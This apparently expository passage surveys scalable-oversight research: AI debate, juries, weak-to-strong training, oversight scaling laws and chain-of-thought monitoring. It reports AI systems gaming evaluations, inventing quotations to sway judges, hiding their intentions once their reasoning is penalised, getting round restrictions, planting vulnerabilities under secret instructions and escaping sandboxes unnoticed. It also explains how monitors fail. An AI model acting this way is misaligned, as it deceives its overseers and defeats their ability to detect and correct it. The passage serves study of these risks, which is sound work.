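When training included a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. The solver's best accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because on tasks without an answer key developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to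 stop training.

Some of that stability may come from gentler training, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. But other evidence suggests that the critic itself contributes. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, adding a critic helped, and letting the solver rebut the critic helped further. With the normal judge, the rebuttal added nothing. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on ten coding questions without any training. Picking the solver's most convincing answer out of 20 lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but not when there was a critic.

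Kenton and colleagues had to restrain the critic to get these results. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. They therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit, set between 50 and 150 words. The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Even with a word limit, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question when arguing before the handicapped judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

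Rewards also overrode instructions. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it ended up arguing against solutions as much as a critic told only to attack. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it soon learned to ignore the instruction because right answers won more often. The researchers acknowledge that this is an easy test of whether debate can correct a misaligned model, since a prompt is much easier to override than a learned aim.

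A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, including when a solution was correct, learned only slowly. A critic trained to give the verdict directly learned well, so the critic had the necessary ability. The judge apparently responded too little or too inconsistently to the critic's arguments to be persuaded.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for debate, because a judge can redo a calculation. The judge has no similar check on whether code is easy to maintain, an example from Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the experiment, so persuasive nonsense may be much harder to recognise in such cases.

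### Judges with predictable weaknesses

Human judges have predictable weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four rhetorical tactics on 369 people who judged AI debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side padded its argument, used jargon, relied on logical fallacies or exploited the judge's tendency to be swayed by what they read first. These tactics shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

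The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect by itself. Two trained debaters would presumably both learn these tactics, and the effects might partly cancel out, but the researchers gave them to only one side at a time.

A judge's predictable errors are more damaging in a debate than random ones, because a debater can steer the argument towards them. Suppose the judge of the refund dispute always mistakes yen for dollars, and 1% of the records are in yen. A random check would go wrong 1% of the time. But Alice can confine the error in her total to a yen refund, counting ¥5,000 as $5,000. When Bob traces the error to that record, the judge opens it and thinks the figure matches Alice's claim. Repeating the debate won't help, because the judge will make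 the same mistake again.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, analyses this vulnerability and proposes juries as a partial remedy. If seven jurors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right 97% of the time. But if a debater finds a question on which a common bias leaves each juror right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 29% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. The institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) instead explores how to structure debates so that arguments stay valid even if a fraction of the human judgements behind them are wrong. This could protect against Alice's yen trick only if her claim did not depend on that one record.

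There is some evidence that human juries help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Juries of AI models have done worse, apparently because the models make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Carro and colleagues found that enlarging a panel from three to seven made no reliable difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, outvoted judges gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong ones 17.7%. In panels that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas, outvoted judges gave up wrong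 answers more often (25.8%) than right ones (18.7%).

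## Can a strong model learn more than a weak supervisor knows?

AI assistance and debate are both meant to improve the judge. Another approach is to accept that the judge will make mistakes and rely on the model to learn something better than its labels. If this works, people could train a system on tasks they do badly themselves, so the approach mainly addresses human supervisors' lack of skill.

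### A small model in place of a person

It is hard to test this with people supervising a system that outperforms them, because nobody could mark the results. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the people:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
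2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. They called this result the strong ceiling.

They scored the student by the share of the gap between the first and third models that it closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

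Suppose the small model puts 60% of the online shop's complaints in the right category, the student 72%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%. The performance gap recovered is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. The score is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as the large model trained on correct labels.

The models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest was pre-trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

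| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
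| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, which added 10 to 20 points |

Nearly every student model outperformed its weaker supervisor, an effect Burns and colleagues named weak-to-strong generalization. But the results were worst for training a reward model, the task closest to real oversight. The researchers could not explain why results differed between tasks, and concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

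The models are old, but the general finding has lasted. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026) still describes weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the gap.

### Why a student can beat its teacher, and why it may not

Suppose a supervisor decides whether refund requests are valid and gets 30% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 70 of every 100 similar requests will have the right label. A student model that treats similar requests alike will learn the majority answer and could end up right almost every time. Now suppose the supervisor gets every gift card request wrong and every other request right, and gift cards make up 30% of requests. The student can learn that pattern as easily as any other, and will then be right 70% of the time, like its supervisor.

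Real mistakes lie between these extremes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A perfect student would agree only when the supervisor was right, so the students had evidently copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, even though they had more capacity to do so.

More training can make the copying worse. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the student should not train too long, and that the supervisor needs to be fairly accurate, with confidence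 that matches its accuracy.

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy changes the loss so that the student also gains from being confident in its own answer. In a simple version, the supervisor's label has weight 1 − a and the student's current answer has weight a. If the two disagree and the student gives its own answer probability p, the loss is

−(1 − a) log(1 − p) − a log p

which is lowest at p = a. With a = 0.7, the student keeps 70% confidence in its answer instead of giving it up. On the language tasks, the researchers' version raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, which is unsurprising because the method also protects a student's own mistakes.

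### What the student must already know

The student in these experiments did not have to learn much from the labels. A model trained on a large part of the internet already has some information about what a valid refund request looks like, and may need the labels mainly to learn which question to answer.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026) tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with students saved at different points in pre-training, 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors, models with about a billion parameters, labelled which answers were more helpful or less harmful. Early versions of the students, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later versions did, and then their accuracy levelled off.

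Their mathematical model of training suggests why. A student that starts close enough to the right answer moves towards it despite the bad labels, while one that starts at random makes no progress. The upper limit on the student's remaining error includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ measures the supervisor's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls towards the right answer. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter, but more training on the same labels doesn't reduce it. The model represents pre-training as a simple statistical procedure that finds the main direction of variation in the data, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict when a real language model will start close enough to the right answer.

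Pre-training may not be enough for harder skills. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with three kinds of weak supervision on versions of a small Llama model. The model learned well only after both extra pre-training and training on examples of explicit reasoning.

Burns and colleagues gave this dependence on prior knowledge as one reason their results may be too optimistic. Their student models had been pre-trained on many human discussions of similar tasks, so they had already encountered examples of good performance. A superhuman system might learn things that no person has written down, and those could be harder to draw out with labels. As a first check, the researchers used an old image classifier to label pictures for a newer vision model that had been pre-trained without labels. The newer model still did much better than the classifier.

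Their other concern was that a language model may copy human mistakes much more easily than those of a smaller model. Its training involves a great deal of predicting what people will say, but little that would teach it a smaller model's particular mistakes. Experiments with small models as supervisors therefore probably understate the risk of producing the "human simulator" from the diamond vault, which reports what a person would believe.

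### Learning which labels to believe

Developers could try to remove a weak supervisor's mistakes before training a student model on its answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The student then trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

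The network must be trained on correct labels, but these can come from a different set of questions. For mathematics, the researchers trained the network on a widely used set of problems, applied it to the teacher's answers on a harder set, and tested the student on AIME competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | All weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
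|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

"All weak labels" means a random selection of the same size, so that only the choice of labels differs.

On general knowledge, the student was far better than its teacher before any training. By Burns and colleagues' formula, it would already have recovered 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measured improvement over the untrained student, which is a fairer test of what the labels contributed. By that measure, training on the weak labels produced 87% of the possible improvement without the filter and 101% with it. The filter made a modest difference on general knowledge and AIME, and a larger one in chess.

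The researchers also built a chain in which each chess student became the next one's teacher. The last student solved 48.2% of puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher.

Weak labels beat correct ones here mainly because the filter changes which puzzles the student learns from. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the student in the table scored 43.6%, still well above the 39.9% it reached with correct labels on other puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but that did not explain the gain in the largest students. A chess engine also rated a few of the teacher's "wrong" moves as better than the official ones.

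The filter worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also relies on reading the internal activity of the weak teacher, which stands for a person, and nobody can read a person's internal activity in the same way. A company with human labellers would need another sign of which labels to trust, such as agreement between labellers, but agreement can't reveal a mistake they all share.

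### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

Companies may also have several weak supervisors to choose from, and picking the most accurate can be a mistake. Suppose supervisor A has an average squared error of 5, of which 4 follows a pattern too complicated for the student to reproduce. Supervisor B has an error of 3, all of it easy to reproduce. The student would inherit an error of 1 from A or 3 from B, so A is the better teacher despite being less accurate.

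*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out this effect for linear students. Roughly, a student is linear if training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set separately. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

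They also proved that unlabelled data cannot settle the choice. They describe two situations that differ only in the right answers. The supervisors give the same labels in both, and the resulting students behave identically. The student trained by the first supervisor has an error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. A developer could not tell which situation they were in by comparing the supervisors with each other.

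A few correct labels can help a lot. Li and Cai's method uses n correct labels of +1 or −1 to weight m supervisors, and its expected error is at most (m − 1)/n above that of the best weighting. For five supervisors and 400 correct labels, that bound is 0.01. The result doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole neural network, and all the experiments used synthetic data. When the researchers built supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34, but they leave open whether this happens with real supervisors.

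A weak supervisor might also be more useful as a critic than as a source of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The process improved answers even when the criticism gave only a general direction, as long as it was not misleading.

### When the score becomes the target

Performance gap recovered is easy to compute, so it is a convenient target for automated research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compared people and Claude at improving weak-to-strong training, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model teaching a 4-billion-parameter one. Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of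 about $18,000.

However, the gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the test in ways its researchers had not anticipated, and now considers designing good tests the main bottleneck. A score of 0.97 on one pair of small models is therefore poor evidence that the underlying problem is nearly solved. The experiment also relied on correct answers to score the agents' ideas, and developers won't have such answers for the tasks where they most need weak-to-strong training.

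### How the odds fall as the gap grows

The student in these experiments was not trying to defeat its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rated both sides with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E₁ and the opponent's is E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

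1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees has a 50% chance of success. The chance falls to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, if the overseer is rated 400 points lower, and to about 1% if it is rated 800 points lower.

A model's skill at a particular kind of oversight can differ from its general ability. The researchers took models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, rated each model separately for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games, and fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability. In an even game, both skills rise point for point with general ability and neither side starts with an advantage, so an overseer 400 points weaker in general ability has a 9% chance of winning. Real games can favour either the overseer or the model trying to evade it.

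| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other methods, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The researchers calculated these figures from the fitted lines, assuming the best choice of intermediate steps (explained in the next section), rather than measuring them directly. The models they tested ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart.

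It may be more informative to compare how overseeing and evading oversight improve as models get stronger. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but no better at evading oversight. In Mafia, they were better at both, but overseeing improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because stronger models improved more as attackers than as reviewers. However, they improved as attackers by producing more faults that worked, and their working faults were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models.

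The games leave out much of what makes oversight difficult. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and deception on instruction may not resemble deception learned in training. Describing an escape in a story is far easier than carrying one out. The planted faults were often obvious to people, while real attacks can be spread over several files. Debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge. No people acted as overseers, so the games provide little evidence about how human skill compares with a model's.

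### Chains of overseers

People could use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next, instead of supervising a far stronger system directly. Each step is easier than supervising the strongest system directly, but every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

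Whether a chain helps depends on who has the advantage when both sides are equally able. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a 400-point gap, first in an even game and then in one where the overseer has a 400-point advantage.

| Number of steps | Even game | Overseer has a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In an even game, splitting the gap into two steps gives the overseer a 24% chance at each step and about a 6% chance overall, compared with 9% for a single step. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best in such a game. If overseers have a head start, two steps help a little with this gap, and in some of their calculations a chain of steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to 95%. A chain can therefore help only when overseers already have an advantage.

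The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, but the researchers tested only single steps. A model that evades its overseer becomes the overseer at the next step and could approve a successor with the same hidden faults. Winning one of these games also doesn't establish that a model should oversee others.

Even a high success rate leaves a considerable risk if the process has to be repeated. If each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of permanently escaping oversight, the chance of keeping control through seven generations is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

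### Making a strong agent more cautious

Weak overseers may also be able to limit what a strong agent does without training it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have the agent propose several actions and give each a utility U. One must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Every overseer scores each action, and the penalty Δ is the total difference between its scores and those of the fallback. The system takes the action with the highest value of

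U − λΔ

where λ sets how cautious the system is. The overseers don't have to agree on the best action. It is enough that their scores change when an action is unusual, though an action they think better than the fallback gets a penalty too.

After each action, someone reports a loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not. The system then adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the acceptable rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the shop chooses α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, and its coding agent proposes three patches:

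| Patch | U | Δ | Value at λ = 0.1 | Value at λ = 0.385 | Value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 3.0 | **0.60** | −0.26 | −2.10 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | **0.41** | 0.10 |
| Minimal (the fallback) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

At λ = 0.1, the shop uses the thorough patch. If that patch turns out to be insecure, λ rises by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and the shop would choose the moderate patch the next time it had the same three patches to choose from. Each harmless action lowers λ by 0.015, so 19 of them cancel one failure, which makes one failure in every 20 actions, the 5% rate the shop asked for.

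The guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. Once λ reaches some level, call it L, the system always picks the fallback, which does no harm, so λ falls again. It can therefore never rise above L + η. Because λ records the running total of failures minus the allowed rate, the average loss over T actions is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value. The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets.

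Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 300 real software faults. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, each seeing the patch and four random files. Always using the thorough patch fixed 29.0% of the faults but introduced vulnerabilities in 55.0% of cases, while always using the minimal patch fixed 12.0% and introduced none. With a 5% target for vulnerabilities, the system introduced them in 5.0% of cases and fixed 14.3% of the faults.

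The rule met its target, but the overseers contributed little. Choosing the thorough patch at random in 9% of cases and the minimal one otherwise would also introduce vulnerabilities 5% of the time, and would fix about 13.5% of the faults. That differs from the rule's result by two or three faults out of 300. The rule did better in a text adventure with ethical choices, where, with a target of 15%, it reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward.

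The guarantee assumes that a harmless fallback always exists, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the system learns after each action whether it did harm. Overman and Bayati extend the result to reports that are late or randomly wrong. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained vulnerabilities because they had asked for them. A software company would have to find the vulnerabilities, and each one the company missed would count as a success and make the system less cautious. The rule would then keep reported harm below 5%, but actual harm could be much higher. Overman and Bayati also say the rule is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred.

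## What do a system's written reasoning and its actions reveal?

A rule that makes an agent more cautious after every failure works only if someone reports the failures. Where agents work faster than people can read, this increasingly falls to monitors, programs that review what a system does and raise alerts. A monitor is usually another language model, and it can often read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. That reasoning may reveal why the agent acted as it did when the finished work does not.

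### What a monitor can read

Suppose the online shop's coding agent can't get the double-click test to pass, so it deletes the test. Its record contains the developer's request, the files it opened, the command that deleted the test, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before or while it acts. Someone who saw only the command might ignore it, since developers often remove outdated tests. But if the agent wrote that deleting the test was the fastest way to finish, someone who read that would have little doubt that it was avoiding the problem.

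The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability can differ between models, so a monitor that works well on one may do badly on the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, much of which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026). OpenAI gave every monitor the model's inputs, along with only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or the full record. It measured each monitor's recall, the share of real misbehaviour that it flagged.

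Reading a model's reasoning can make misbehavior much easier to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for reward hacking by a model doing coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far more of it than one that saw only the actions, even though the monitor was less capable than the model it was checking. It didn't have to find the hack in the code if the model had already described it in its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that misbehaving models often state their intentions openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

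### Why hard tasks push models to write

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explain why models reason in text. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through the network's layers from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only by becoming part of the text, which the network then processes to produce the next token.

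Suppose, to simplify, that a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. The network can finish a 60-step calculation without writing anything down. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the network has to write down intermediate results at least nine times. This text serves as its working memory, and people can usually follow it because the network learned to write from human language.

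Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model needs to write out from reasoning that it writes out only by habit. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour in the habitual kind, but it can't conclude much from a clean chain of thought, because the model could have reasoned through the damaging part without writing it down. The case for relying on monitors is therefore strongest if the most serious harms take long planning. The researchers think this is likely for sabotage or for a model copying itself out of a company's control, but they leave the question open and expect some dangerous actions to need little thought.

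Even on a hard task, the text may contain only the innocent part of the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz compares the model to a revolutionary who can still use a notebook to write down train times, even though the secret police will read it.

### What happens when developers punish bad thoughts

Most training of reasoning models rewards only the final result, so a model gains nothing by leaving its intentions out of its written reasoning. A developer who finds "Let's hack" in the chain of thought may want to penalise such statements. When Baker and colleagues tested such a penalty, the models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

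Suppose an agent can't solve a problem honestly. Cheating earns one point, and a monitor deducts half a point if the agent's reasoning admits it. An honest failure therefore scores 0, an admitted cheat 0.5 and a silent cheat 1. Even with the penalty, cheating scores higher than failing honestly, and hiding the cheat scores highest. Training on the monitor's verdicts thus makes the monitor less effective, and the developer may mistake the falling number of alerts for an improvement.

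OpenAI worked with the evaluation group Apollo Research to study models that deliberately withhold or distort information relevant to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training its o3 model to reason about written rules against deception reduced such behaviour from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. The company pointed out that this training can either remove deception or teach a model to hide it better, and that both results look the same from outside. The researchers read the model's reasoning to tell them apart, which works only if training has not interfered with that reasoning.

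Training can also shape the chain of thought indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also make its reasoning look good. People who see the reasoning while they rate answers may reward more presentable reasoning. A length penalty can cut out steps that a monitor needs. Process supervision, by contrast, shapes the text directly by rewarding good reasoning steps, so it may improve a model's reasoning while making the text a less reliable guide to its motives.

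The researchers conclude that the chain of thought is useful but fragile. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a company might return to an earlier version of a model if later training has made it harder to monitor, or accept slightly less monitorability in exchange for a large gain in alignment. The researchers make no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, since a company whose customers read it would feel pressure to make it look safe.

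### Monitoring inside a company

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of AI. In layer 0, probes read the network's internal activity. In layer 1, a model reviews what the agent did. In layer 2, an investigative agent looks further, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People then respond, ideally before an incident gets worse.

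Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and the company checks these actions in three layers. Automatic screening sends 95% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones to a model for review. The model sends 90% of the harmful actions it reviews and 1% of the harmless ones to an investigating agent, which then passes on 95% of the harmful actions it receives and 10% of the harmless ones.

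| Stage | Harmful actions remaining | Harmless actions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 |
| After screening | 95 | 19,998 |
| After a model's review | 86 | 200 |
| After an investigation | 81 | 20 |

People must review 101 cases, most of them real. At ten minutes each, that takes 17 hours, compared with 167,000 hours to check every action. Layers like these mainly reduce the time oversight takes. They also miss a few harmful actions at every stage, 19 in total here, and nobody at the company knows that number. Staff would have to check about 146,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 19.

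A company can learn more about its monitors by testing them on planted cases. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. Such tests measure what share of misbehaviour the monitors catch, but only for the kinds that somebody thought to include.

An earlier version of the system used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's strongest model, to review 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, including everything the agents saw, wrote and did. People examined the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents getting around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI described the models as too eager to finish the task and said it had seen no sabotage or scheming in real use. According to SecurityBrief, a technology news site, the monitor also scored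 perfectly in a test in which agents tried to sabotage code changes. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic, so some sabotage may have gone undetected.

Monitors can also look for failures that nobody has listed. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges at OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened, then assessed whether the model was to blame. In one case, the model had answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost their data. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's Model Spec. More capable judges were better at finding real problems and rating their severity. But the method depends on users being unhappy, and people often like flattery,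 so it will tend to miss conversations in which a model misleads someone pleasantly.

### More than twenty ways to lose oversight

Monitors rely on evidence from features of current models that developers never designed for that purpose. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2026, assesses how long those features might last. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade and concludes that the current foundations of oversight will probably erode unless someone intervenes.

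| Source of evidence | What it offers now | What threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The most informative signal for monitors | Models that reason internally or control what they write |
| Actions | A minimum of oversight where harm is obvious | Harmful actions that look like ordinary work |
| Memories and messages between agents | Text that people can read | Memories stored as numbers, or parameters that keep changing in use |
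| Tests before release | Evidence of how a model behaves | Models that recognise a test |
| Internal activity | Simple methods already in some use | Advanced methods that are not yet ready |

The report also rates how likely and how severe each problem is. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI research becomes fully automated. These ratings are judgements, and each pathway is uncertain, but the overall conclusion doesn't depend on being certain about any one of them. Twenty independent pathways with a 10% chance each would give an 88% chance that at least one occurs. Many of the actual pathways share causes, though, such as more reinforcement learning. This lowers the chance that anything goes wrong but makes it more likely that several safeguards fail together.

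AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagreed on basic questions, including whether developers will switch to latent reasoning, in which a model thinks in its internal state instead of in text. If they do, one of the best sources of evidence will disappear. The experts also disagreed about whether developers could then manage by watching only a model's actions and blocking, undoing or regenerating the suspicious ones. Those who doubt this want stronger evidence before release that the model itself is aligned. That makes it more important to know whether staged tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal anything about its real behaviour, which the experts also disputed. Some expected that training models to be honest and open about their reasoning would carry over to real use, while others thought a model might learn to be open only in training.

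In the personal view of Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, current oversight is "Not great, not terrible". Models that deliberately misbehave usually get caught, either through their reasoning or because they admit it. Faults that a model is unaware of are much harder to find. Taylor adds that this is a lower standard than scalable oversight sets.

Because different methods may fail for the same reasons, the recommendations are that developers use several that are unlikely to fail together, and keep the most informative ones out of training so that they remain an independent check. Developers should also state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last. Otherwise, a company could keep citing evidence from a method that has stopped working.

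### What AISI found by December

Seven months later, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) presented measurements and reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The main figures are in the Chinese news site's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The last row below comes from OpenAI's own tests, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

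| Measure | Earlier models | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written reasoning, in a strong student's time | About 6 minutes | GPT-6 Astra: about 40 minutes |
| Attempted escapes from the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alert | Under 15% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 45% |
| Success at following instructions about the content or form of its reasoning, for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking: 1.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 16.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 60.9% |

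The first result bears on the argument from necessity. If, without writing out its reasoning, a model can solve problems that take a strong competition student 40 minutes, it can do more kinds of harm without writing anything revealing. The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are. In September, when AISI's estimate for Astra was about 30 minutes, it warned that the figure might be inflated because the problems could have been in the model's training data. OpenAI has not released the mode without reasoning, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

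In the sandbox test, models tried to get out of a restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. Mythos escaped unnoticed in 45% of the episodes in which it did not refuse to try. It refused in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The result suggests that relying on actions alone is risky, but it is weak evidence of how often a released model would try to escape, because AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

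The third row measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what it writes in its chain of thought. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* in March 2026, but six months later its newest model had much less difficulty doing so. AISI likewise found recent models better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave these models explicit instructions, and it has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

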